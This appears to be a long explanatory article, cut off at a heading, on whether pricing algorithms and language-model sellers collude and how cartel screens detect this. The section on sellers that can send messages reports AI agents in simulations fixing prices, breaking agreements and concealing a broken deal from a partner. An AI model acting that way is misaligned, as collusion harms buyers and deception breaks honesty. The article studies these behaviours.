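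A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the algorithm would then compete against a rival it had never trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from separate training runs and kept learning switched off, average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Calvano's team re-matched sellers that could still learn, and the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered only partly over tens of thousands of rounds. Even that partial recovery would take months at ten minutes a round.

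The simulated sellers also had few prices to choose from. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of possible prices from 15 to 200, average prices fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly price. The researchers did not lengthen the training to match, so some of the fall may have occurred because the sellers had not finished learning.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* tests simpler algorithms that learn faster and are probably closer to what shops would use. Most of them reached competitive prices. UCB and Q-learning failed to do so only when a small number of sellers all used the same algorithm. When sellers used different algorithms, prices fell quickly. More than 130 companies were selling pricing software by 2021, so rivals may often use different products. But if a few products dominate a market, sellers could end up with the same algorithm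 without planning to.

The objection about speed is weaker for newer methods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that neural-network algorithms learned to collude faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs. Sivachandran and Paleja also found collusion among sellers that used a neural network instead of the table.

Evidence from real markets shows that pricing software can raise prices, but not that it learns the way these simulated sellers do. Besides the German petrol stations, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study by the economist Leon Musolff that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Sellers can produce such patterns with fixed rules they wrote themselves. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* leaves open whether random trial and error resembles the way real pricing software learns.

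The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that learning algorithms can keep prices high than that they will fight recognisable price wars. An algorithm has to train against a particular rival for a very long time to learn punishment, whereas two sellers can overlook the gain from undercutting simply because they use the same software. The objection about training time does not apply to language-model sellers.

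## What do prices look like when the sellers are language models?

In an early experiment with language-model sellers, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*) had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for their Q-learning price experiment. Prices settled above the competitive level within 300 rounds, whereas Q-learning had taken hundreds of thousands.

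### Two sellers that cannot talk

In each round, GPT-4 received a prompt with its unit cost, both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself the round before. The prompt instructed it to maximise long-run profit but did not mention collusion, describe demand or state that the rival was a computer. The sellers could not exchange messages.

Each unit cost the sellers $1. The competitive price was $1.47, above cost because the products differed, and the fully collusive price was $1.92. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts that differed by a few lines. One prompt repeated the instruction to do nothing that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and included a reminder that a seller with a lower price than its rival usually sells more.

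With the undercutting prompt, prices in the last 50 rounds averaged $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and collusive prices. With the profitability prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above $1.92, and total profits were close to the maximum. A shop owner could write either prompt without intending to collude.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the profitability prompt. The average price was $1.79. If both sellers had charged that price in every round, their profit gain would have been 89%. It was 43%, so prices must have differed between the two sellers or from one run to another. An investigator who saw only the average price would overestimate the sellers' profits.

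The price record would probably not show a price war. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a seller with the profitability prompt cut its own by about one cent on average in the next round, and about half of that response remained a round later. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a reward-and-punishment scheme, and prices did rise by about four cents when they added a warning about price wars to a seller's notes. But their calculation treats price cuts and price rises alike, so it can't distinguish punishment from simple imitation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the same doubt about Q-learning.

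Prices also stayed high when demand varied randomly, by about 5% in either direction at the collusive price. The sellers could still see each other's prices, so this did not test the Green-Porter model.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. With the profitability prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the fully collusive one. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The two sellers usually ended up at similar prices whether those prices were high or low, so an investigator could not have used matching prices to identify the collusive runs.

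### When the two sellers differ

Real sellers are unlikely to use the same model with the same prompt and data. Keppo and colleagues therefore changed one thing at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same market. They ran each pairing ten times and stopped a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

Their patient sellers had a discount factor of 0.95, while their short-sighted sellers had a discount factor of zero and so cared only about the current round. In the pairing with unequal data, only one seller could see its rival's past prices. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini, with five runs per pairing. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the profit gain if both sellers charged the average price.

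| Model | Pair of sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unequal data | $1.58 | 7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Large and small version | $1.78 | 21% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | Both patient | $2.31 | 57% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | One patient, one short-sighted | $2.00 | 36% | 96% |
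| GPT-5-mini | Unequal data | $2.09 | 42% | 83% |

When the sellers were DeepSeek-R1 models, differences in patience or data cut the price increase by more than half. Their extra profit fell by a smaller proportion, because the first few cents above the competitive price add the most profit.

The GPT-5-mini results are evidence against the main finding, although Keppo and colleagues count them as support because prices were lower when the sellers differed. The two patient sellers had priced so far above $1.92, the fully collusive level, that they drove away many of their buyers. Differences between the sellers brought the price closer to that level, which probably raised the sellers' profits.

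Two short-sighted DeepSeek-R1 sellers charged $1.47, exactly the competitive price. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers charged about $1.05, although each would have earned more in the same round by charging more. Fish and colleagues had also told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but this hardly changed the average price. Telling a model to be impatient may therefore have almost no effect, the expected effect or too much effect.

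A variance screen would be little use in these markets. In one run with two patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers, the settled prices had standard deviations of about one cent and half a cent. In a run with one patient and one short-sighted seller, prices were at least as steady at a much lower level, and prices also settled when both sellers were short-sighted. Costs and demand never changed, so competing sellers had no reason to change their prices either.

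### Four sellers from four companies

*Who Leads and Who Collects* tested markets with four sellers, using cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. The sellers could see one another's prices but could not send messages. In these markets, the competitive price is $1.33 and the fully collusive price is $2.05. Each of the 11 combinations ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the table covers the last 50 rounds of each run. A run counts as settled if at most five of those 50 rounds had a price change by any seller.

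| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | $2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | $1.55 | 3 |
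| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | $1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers had the highest prices and the lowest profits. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to around $3 and many buyers bought nothing. The sellers were neither colluding nor competing fiercely, but an investigator who looked only at prices would suspect a cartel, or fierce competition if they looked only at profits.

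The four Claude sellers would look much more like a textbook cartel. They usually settled on a single price within 15 rounds, without exchanging messages, and kept it. But half of the DeepSeek markets settled close to the competitive price, and their prices were often just as steady. So a flat price shared by all four sellers could be collusive or competitive.

A screen for a sudden rise in margins would also fail. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, both above the fully collusive price. In those markets prices fell during the first 30 rounds or so, then stopped falling before they reached the competitive level. A real market might still show a rise if sellers switched from competitive human pricing to these models.

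### The leader earns less

Gemini's high opening price tended to leave prices higher across the whole market. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged $1.79. The DeepSeek sellers had a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers and 24% for DeepSeek sellers in DeepSeek-only markets.

This is how economists expect price leadership to work. The leader keeps the price up and loses some customers to followers that charge slightly less. In this experiment, the leader rarely reacted to being undercut. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. Prices stayed high without a price war and with little punishment for undercutting.

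In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. An investigator who targeted the seller that kept prices high would find that it gained relatively little, while the seller that earned the most would look like a discounter.

The leader does not always earn less, however. When Keppo and colleagues paired a large model with a small one, the large model set the price level early and the small one gradually followed. The large model then settled about five cents below the small one and took some of its sales.

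### Does variety protect buyers?

The best evidence that variety among sellers keeps prices closer to the competitive level comes from the market with one seller of each model. Its average profit gain was only 2%, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learning seller that had already finished training. In ten runs, the two never settled, and the final price was only about 2% above the competitive level. When the Q-learning seller kept learning, the final price was 8% above it. Real sellers may differ in their models, prompts, data and patience all at once, so these experiments could understate the effect of variety.

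But mixing models did not reliably lower prices or profits. Across all the mixed markets in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the average profit gain was 31%, compared with 40% in the single-model markets, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude did better together than either did in single-model markets. The results for individual mixtures are all uncertain because, with seven mixtures tested, one or two may look unusual by chance. The result for markets with one of each model is the best supported, but it still depends on which statistical test is used.

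*Institutional AI* also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Its sellers chose quantities of two products instead of prices. In the earlier experiment it was based on, each language-model firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. A price screen might miss this division of the market, which would be easier to see in a record of what each firm sells.

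The number of sellers also affects prices. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These figures understate the markups because they all use the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. The four sellers charged $1.63, which is 23% above the competitive price for four sellers, $1.33, and about the same markup as with two sellers. With five sellers, the corrected markup is about 15%.

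More sellers still made collusion harder. The three-seller markets reached $2.00, the fully collusive price for three, while the four-seller markets got less than halfway from the competitive price to the collusive one. The four-seller markets took 542 rounds to settle, compared with 208 for three sellers, and the five-seller markets never settled. The corrected figures show that even five sellers were not enough to bring prices down to the competitive level.

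The experiments suggest that language-model sellers commonly set prices above the competitive level, but how far above depends heavily on which models are in the market. Mixing different models often lowers prices, but it can also have no effect, or bring in a seller whose high opening price leads the others to raise theirs.

The effects of telling sellers not to collude are just as unpredictable. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a similar warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered prices, but some stayed above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits worked better, as did adding a third seller that competed actively. In *Institutional AI*, a ban on collusion in the prompt had no reliable effect, and only outside enforcement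 reduced collusion.

### What happens when sellers can send messages?

Sellers that can send messages can agree on a price directly instead of finding one by trial and error. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game among three to eight AI agents with the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

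Without the channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the two cable shops' prices would also match if they competed. The report does not give the difference between the matched price and cost, which would distinguish collusion from competition.

Agents have made similar agreements in simulated auctions. The post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a market with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat channel. The researchers told the agents only to maximise profit, and models from every major developer used the chat to set minimum prices. In one message, a seller proposed that all the sellers ask for 63 in the next round. An investigator with only the price data would see asking prices converge on one number, which can also happen without any chat.

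The longest record of such agreements comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents operate vending machines at the same location. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement, and the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

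Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports price-fixing cartels in other business simulations, in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also dealt with the other agents much more overall, which gave it more chances to make agreements.

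The agents often broke their agreements. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July 2026 simulation in which three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Claude Opus 5 in that test, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week.

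Stigler would recognise this behaviour, but an investigator without access to the messages might mistake prices of $2.15, $2.15 and $2.14 for ordinary competition between shops that watch each other closely. A sudden rise to $2.15 with no change in the wholesale price would be more suspicious.

Messages between sellers matter legally even when they have little effect on prices. Four Claude sellers that settle on $1.91 without exchanging messages have no agreement for a court to find, whereas the vending agents put their agreement in writing.

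### Language-model sellers in real markets

There is very little evidence from outside these simulations. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that firms had started using language models for pricing too recently to produce much public data. They mention Delta Air Lines, which had announced that generative AI would help set some of its domestic fares. Fish and colleagues also mention Virgin Atlantic. Neither paper reports how fares changed on routes where competing airlines both used such tools, which would be the most important comparison.

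Fish and colleagues also cite a study of AI pricing in general, which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Much of that growth came before language models could set prices. More profitable firms may also have been more likely to adopt AI pricing.

Language models have run real shops in a few trials. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop. That December, the company and the Wall Street Journal tested a vending kiosk run by an AI agent, which bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. A trial with one shop can show whether a model is able to run a business, but not how several such sellers would price against one another.

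## What can a screen see when the price paid is hidden?

In most of the experiments with automated sellers, buyers paid the posted price and the researchers could record it. In real markets, the posted price may be only a starting point. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, write that when sellers negotiate with industrial buyers, list prices often have nothing to do with what the buyers pay. A screen that uses only posted prices can therefore flag competing sellers and miss a cartel.

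### How the two prices come apart

Coupons and loyalty discounts lower the price after the page displays it, and shipping charges raise it. A seller can also choose a price for each visitor. Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, defines surveillance pricing as offering the same product to two people at different prices based on their personal data.

American lawmakers have started to restrict surveillance pricing. New Jersey banned it in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026), and Seattle followed in October. On 12 November the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The bill exempts transparent discounts such as loyalty programmes and student offers (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*,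 2026), so buyers there would still pay different prices for the same product. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) describes a milder federal proposal from August that would sometimes require businesses to disclose that a price is personalised. This notice would not tell a researcher what anyone else paid. The spread of these laws also does not show how common personalised prices are.

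When software agents bargain, the price may exist only in their conversation. In the experiments of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a buyer's agent makes an opening offer, the two agents take turns, and the current proposed price when the buyer accepts becomes the transaction price. The researchers needed another language model to extract each proposed price from the dialogue. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace where agents trade on behalf of consumers. The agents can bargain by private message and are instructed not to reveal the most they would pay.

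Sometimes there is no common product to compare. The language-model merchants in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) assemble and price a different package for each customer. Two customers may pay different amounts because one bought more support or a longer warranty, and a screen would have to adjust for those differences before comparing prices.

Paid placement causes a different problem, because the buyer's payment is visible but the seller doesn't keep all of it. Suppose several shops sell a cable for $9, and each has a unit cost of $6 and pays the platform $2.80 in advertising per sale, which leaves it 20 cents. The $9 price may look collusive even though the shops are competing hard for the top of the page. If they stopped outbidding one another, they could keep most of the $2.80 without changing their prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce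 Platforms* (2025) found evidence that prices might be lower when algorithms set both prices and advertising bids, possibly because sellers who bid less for placement have lower costs to recover.

### Two cable markets over five weeks

Two invented markets each have two cable shops whose unit cost, including delivery, changes from week to week. In the coupon market, both shops post $9 every week but compete through private coupons, which bring the price paid down to 10 cents above cost. In the shipping market, the shops collude. Their posted prices follow costs closely, but they adjust the shipping charge so that every buyer pays $9 in total.

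| Week | Unit cost | Coupon market: posted | Coupon market: paid | Shipping market: posted | Shipping market: paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $9.00 | $6.10 | $6.10 | $9.00 |
| 2 | $5.40 | $9.00 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $9.00 |
| 3 | $6.60 | $9.00 | $6.70 | $6.70 | $9.00 |
| 4 | $6.60 | $9.00 | $6.70 | $6.70 | $9.00 |
| 5 | $5.40 | $9.00 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $9.00 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.100 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

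A variance screen applied to posted prices flags the coupon market, where the shops compete, and clears the shipping market, where they collude. Posted prices in the shipping market vary about as much as frozen perch prices did after the perch cartel collapsed. When applied to the prices buyers paid, the screen classifies both markets correctly.

A screen based on the coefficient of variation can still work when discounts are hidden. If every buyer gets 10% off, the mean and the standard deviation both fall by 10%, so the coefficient stays the same. The screen fails when discounts change over time in ways that the posted price does not reflect.

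Personalised prices can distort a screen's results even when it uses transaction prices. Stigler expected colluding sellers to want a fairly complex set of prices, because they lose profit if they ignore the differences among buyers. Suppose two colluding shops charge home users $8 and offices $10. If offices make up half of the sales one week and 80% the next, the average price rises from $9 to $9.60 although neither shop has changed its prices. A screen based on the weekly average would register this change in customers as a change in prices. To avoid the error, an investigator would have to track each group of buyers separately, which requires knowing how the sellers' software groups them.

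### Can software hide a discount from every rival?

Stigler remarked that nobody could advertise a price cut widely without a rival hearing of it. Private automated offers cast doubt on that, but they stay secret only if buyers very rarely leak them. By Stigler's formula, a seller that gives a discount to 100,000 buyers and wants at most a 10% chance of exposure needs each buyer's chance of leaking it to be no more than about one in a million.

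Rivals can also search for hidden discounts. If a shop gives a discount to a random 5% of visitors, a rival that checks the shop's prices from 100 unrelated accounts has a 99.4% chance of seeing the discount at least once. But if the shop restricts the offer to people with a long purchase history, new test accounts won't qualify, and the discount could reach thousands of customers without the rival's price-checking software detecting it.

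Automated buyers have the opposite effect. A person may not bother to tell other shops about a 50-cent discount, but a buying agent can quote it to all of them with almost no effort to try to get one to match it. Sellers would then hear of more discounts, though they would have to work out which ones the agents had made up.

Stigler's remark may therefore no longer hold for a seller with good data on its customers. His test still applies, because it relies on customers switching sellers, not on leaks.

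A ban on surveillance pricing would stop shops from using personal data to charge some customers more, but it could have the unwanted side effect of stopping a cartel member from using the same data to aim secret discounts at its rivals' customers. The discounts that remained legal would be those that rivals can see and match.

### Why price wars can fail when sellers see only sales

If prices are private, a cartel has to monitor its members through their sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume that each seller knows how much the others sold but not at what price. They had in mind cartels like the one in citric acid, whose members hired an accounting firm to audit one another's sales reports.

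Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that in a broad class of markets, sellers can't sustain any collusion by planning to start a price war whenever one seller's share gets too large, however patient the sellers are.

In their example, a price war starts when either of two sellers has more than 70% of the market. The following numbers are not from their paper. Suppose ten customers each choose one of the two sellers at random when prices are equal. Each seller then has a 5.5% chance of winning eight or more customers, so a war starts by chance in 10.9% of periods. Now suppose one seller secretly cuts its price just enough that each customer chooses it with a probability of 51%. Its chance of winning eight or more rises to 6.2%, but its rival's falls to 4.8%, so a war starts in 11.0% of periods, almost the same as before.

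The two changes cancel more exactly as the cut gets smaller. A slightly lower price brings in extra sales at no extra risk of war, so no common price above the competitive level is safe from undercutting. A large cut that increased the probability to 70% would raise the chance of war to 38%, but sellers can undermine the agreement with small, profitable cuts.

Green and Porter's price wars can deter cheating because a firm that overproduces always lowers the price that every firm sees. But market shares add up to 100%, so one seller's gain is another's loss, and a price war that punishes both sellers equally gives neither a reason to keep its price high.

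The proof assumes that total sales don't depend on the price and that a small cut moves only a few customers. The second assumption fails in the original cable market, where a one-cent cut takes every customer. Price wars could work there, because with ten customers choosing at random, one shop would win all ten by luck only once in 512 periods. When total sales depend only slightly on the price, the sellers can collude only slightly. Harrington and Skrzypacz think sales depend this weakly on price for products such as lysine, which is too small a part of the cost of animal feed for buyers to cut back much when its price rises.

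### Paying the seller that fell short

The way out is to treat the seller that sold too much differently from the one that sold too little. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme, each seller pays a fee, z, for every unit it sells, and the other sellers divide the money equally. With n sellers, the net payment is

net payment = [n/(n − 1)] × z × (own sales − equal share of total sales)

Suppose two shops sell slightly different cables at a unit cost of $6 and would charge $7 if they competed. They agree that each will pay the other $1 for every cable it sells. Selling one more cable then costs a shop the $1 fee, plus the $1 it would have received if the other shop had made the sale. Each shop behaves as though its unit cost were $8, and the price rises from $7 to $9. Neither has to check what the other charges. At a 1994 meeting of the lysine cartel, an executive of the American producer Archer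 Daniels Midland told the others "I frankly don't care what you sell it for" after asking for assurance about the company's sales.

If one shop sells 110 cables and the other sells 90, the first pays the second $20, or $2 for each cable above its equal share of 100. The agreement also raised the price by $2. The payment per cable always equals the price increase where competing sellers add a fixed amount to their costs, so an investigator who found the payments could use them to estimate the overcharge.

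But sellers rarely make these payments openly. A seller above its quota can instead buy the product from a seller below its quota, at an inflated price if necessary. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes a November 1991 meeting at which the citric acid cartel decided that one member, Haarmann and Reimer, had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. Such purchases attracted little attention because producers in these markets also bought from one another for ordinary reasons. Payments were more open under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, in which a country paid $4 for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below it.

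A variance screen would do badly against this scheme even with perfect data on transaction prices. Each shop still prices competitively, but from a higher apparent cost, so its price still follows real costs. With the weekly costs in the table above, the coefficient of variation would be 0.086 under competition and 0.067 under the scheme, a much smaller change than in the frozen perch case. The scheme also works with personalised pricing, where sellers charge every customer a different price.

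### What market shares can reveal

Members of a quota cartel compare their sales with their targets and correct any difference. The vitamins cartel did this every quarter. At a meeting in January 1995, Archer Daniels Midland reported lysine sales of 68,334 tons for the year, 2% above its target of about 67,000.

Steady market shares are weak evidence by themselves, since loyal customers produce them too. A seller that corrects its share during the year leaves a more distinctive pattern. If its monthly share varies randomly by about 3 percentage points and each month is independent, its yearly share should vary by 3/√12, or about 0.9 points. A yearly share that varied by only 0.2 points would suggest that the seller slowed down or caught up before the year ended. An investigator could run this test without price data, though it is not in either of Harrington and Skrzypacz's papers, and annual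 supply contracts or limited stock could produce the same pattern.

Harrington and Skrzypacz find it puzzling that cartels use quotas when they could assign each customer to one seller. Any sale to another member's customer would then prove cheating, and no one would have to interpret market shares.

### What if sales are hidden too?

On a marketplace, a seller usually knows only its own sales. The lysine producers had the same problem, so each month they phoned or mailed their figures to a manager at Ajinomoto, a cartel member, who compiled a scorecard for the group. A producer that reported higher sales might have to buy from the others, so each had a reason to underreport. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors.

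In Harrington and Skrzypacz's 2011 model, the cartel discourages members from under-reporting their sales by making its own collapse more likely when total reported sales are low. This works only if demand is fairly steady, because otherwise honest reports of weak demand would end the cartel too often. In a version where total sales are equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, the top of the range must be less than n/(n − 2) times the bottom, where n is the number of sellers. The limit is three times with three sellers and twice with four.

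Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On communication and collusion*, found that sellers can collude without the payments. They used Stigler's setting, in which sellers can't see their rivals' prices or sales, and added reports that nobody can verify. Under certain conditions, sellers can collude nearly perfectly with these reports but always fall well short without them.

Sellers who charge similar prices tend to have good and bad weeks together. Suppose two sellers each have a good week half the time, and their weeks match 90% of the time when their prices are equal. If one secretly cuts its price, their weeks no longer move together, but the rival's share of bad weeks rises only from 50% to 55%, so the rival would hardly notice the cut from its own sales.

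Suppose both sellers now report whether each week was good or bad, and risk a price war if their reports differ. Honest sellers disagree in 10% of weeks. A seller that cheats can no longer use its own sales to predict the other seller's report, so its best guess is always "bad". That guess is right 55% of the time, so the reports differ in 45% of weeks. Cheating therefore raises the chance of a bad signal by 35 percentage points, compared with five without the reports. Honest sellers have no reason to lie, because their own week is the best guide to what the other will report.

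This kind of collusion involves no side payments and needs no quotas. An outsider with sales data would see the sellers' sales rise and fall together, with an occasional price war after their sales diverged. But the sales of competing sellers with equal prices would also rise and fall together, so the best evidence would be the reports the sellers exchange. Two language-model sellers could exchange these reports anywhere, as one-word messages.

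Reports can also make price wars rarer. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) shows that sellers who exchange sales figures after an unexpected swing can shift market share back to the seller that lost it instead of starting a price war. The reports may help even if nobody can verify them and the true figures become public later. A cartel that talks often could therefore have fewer of the price wars that outsiders know how to look for.

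Antitrust authorities allow firms to exchange total sales, often through a third party, on the reasoning that a total does not identify who cut prices. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, use Stigler's model to examine that reasoning. The reasoning looks doubtful in the example above, where the threat of a price war deters cheating although the reports never identify the cheat. With only two sellers, each can also find the other's sales by subtracting its own from the total. A platform that gives sellers a weekly sales total for their product may be supplying part of what a cartel needs.

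### Which screens still work?

A researcher who has only scraped prices first has to find out whether buyers pay them, and test purchases can help. If 50 random purchases all go through at the posted price, probably no more than about 6% of sales involve a discount. But accounts created for the test may never receive the personal offers that regular customers get. Where buyers do pay the posted price, or a stable percentage of it, the usual price screens still work.

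None of the price screens can run on sales data alone. An investigator can still look for yearly market shares that are too steady given the monthly ones, customers who never change sellers, and sellers that buy from their competitors after a good year. These are signs of particular ways of running a cartel, so they would miss sellers that keep prices high without quotas or assigned customers. The signs also don't show whether the price is high.

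A platform's transaction data make price screens usable again, provided that prices include shipping, are net of coupons, and are compared for the same package and kind of buyer. The data also allow a comparison that Stigler proposed for court records. He predicted that colluding sellers would charge higher and less varied prices in public bidding than in private negotiation, where they can cheat. A platform could compare posted-price sales with negotiated sales of the same product, adjusting for order size. A large gap would suggest that sellers were privately undercutting a collusive posted price, although competing sellers may also discount for buyers who bargain. The comparison would miss a cartel that used Harrington and Skrzypacz's payments, because its members would have no reason to charge less in private.

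## Can a screen tell collusion from changes in demand?

An investigator who has every transaction price can still mistake a fall in demand for a price war, because prices may drop when demand does, whether or not the sellers collude. Demand also affects how stable a cartel is, and economists' models differ on whether a cartel's prices should fall when demand is high or when it is low.

### Why Green and Porter assumed steady demand

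In the Green-Porter model, each week's demand shock comes from the same distribution and is independent of the week before. A low price therefore doesn't help predict next week's demand, and the cartel can use the same trigger price and restricted output in every collusive week. If weak demand tended to last, a low price would also be a sign of lower future profits. The firms would then have less to lose from a price war, and the cartel would have to keep adjusting its trigger price.

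The investigator relies on the same assumption when estimating the trigger price from a price record, because averages over a long record approach the true ones when the odds stay fixed. Green and Porter admitted that independent shocks were a restrictive assumption. The economist James Friedman had suggested to them that, for a durable good, this week's price might be the best forecast of next week's. Many products on online marketplaces are durable, including charging cables.

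A trend in demand makes the trigger price harder to estimate. The two-firm cartel in the earlier example has an average price of $150 in collusive weeks and a trigger price of $139. If demand shrinks by 2% a year, the average collusive price will be about $138 after four years. A cartel that kept the old trigger price would then start a price war after more than half of its collusive weeks, so a sensible cartel would lower the trigger to about $128. An economist who assumed a single trigger price for all four years would get an estimate that was wrong for most of that period.

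Seasonal changes in demand can look like price wars even when there is no cartel. Suppose the same two firms always compete, so the price is usually around $100, but demand is 30% lower for ten weeks every winter. The price drops to about $70 for those ten weeks and then jumps back. Green and Porter's hypothetical cartel also had about one ten-week price war a year.

An investigator could still recognise the season, because the low prices come in the same weeks every year. The price just before each drop is also ordinary, whereas a Green-Porter price war always follows a price below the trigger. In his railroad study, Porter accounted for the season with a variable for ice on the Great Lakes.

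A lasting change in demand is harder to recognise. If demand falls permanently by a third, the competing firms' price drops from $100 to $67 and stays there. A method that sorts weeks into two regimes could label the years before the fall as collusion and the years after it as a price war.

### Why a cartel might cut prices in a boom

In Green and Porter's model, firms can't see demand. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) assumes instead that every firm learns how strong demand is before it sets its price, and later sees what the others charged. Undercutting is then most tempting in a boom, when there is more business to take. The punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal, so it is no harsher after a boom than after a slump.

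Suppose twice as many buyers come to the cable market on half of all days, at random, and both shops know each morning whether the day will be busy. At $9, each shop earns $225 on an ordinary day and $450 on a busy one. A shop that undercuts by a cent also takes the other shop's share, so it gains another $225 or $450. If the punishment is permanent competition, it loses an average of $337.50 a day from the next day on, which is worth 337.5 × δ/(1 − δ) today. This loss outweighs the $450 gain on a busy day only if δ is at least 0.571.

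If δ is 0.55, the shops can't sustain $9 on busy days, but they can still collude. At a busy-day price of $7.61, a shop that undercuts the others would gain about $354 and lose the same amount in future profits. The most profitable plan they can sustain is therefore to charge $9 on ordinary days and $7.61 on busy ones.

Shops that react within a day would have a δ far above 0.55 and could charge $9 every day. Rotemberg and Saloner used low discount factors because permanent punishment is unrealistic. Their result is also weaker when firms choose quantities. In their example of this, the collusive price still rises in a boom, but by less than a monopolist's would.

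The "price war" in this model is a lower collusive price that removes the temptation to undercut, so no seller cheats or carries out a punishment.

Rotemberg and Saloner found some support for the theory in American industries. Between 1947 and 1981, real cement price growth was roughly half a point to one point lower for each extra percentage point of economic growth. This contradicts the common view that cement cartels broke down in recessions, though the regressions leave out other influences, such as capacity. Rotemberg and Saloner also cite the economist Timothy Bresnahan, who found that competition best explained car prices in the boom year of 1955, while collusion best explained them in 1954 and 1956.

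Their third case was the railroad cartel, whose worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the years when the railroads carried the most grain. But low rates attract grain, so the wars may have caused the heavy traffic. Ice on the lakes is better evidence, since the railroads could not affect it. Between April and December, ice closed the lake route for 58 to 69 days in the three war years and for 35 to 58 days in the others. That fits the theory, but not closely, because the route was closed for 58 days in both 1883 and 1884, and Porter's estimates show no price war in 1883.

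### Does it matter where demand is heading?

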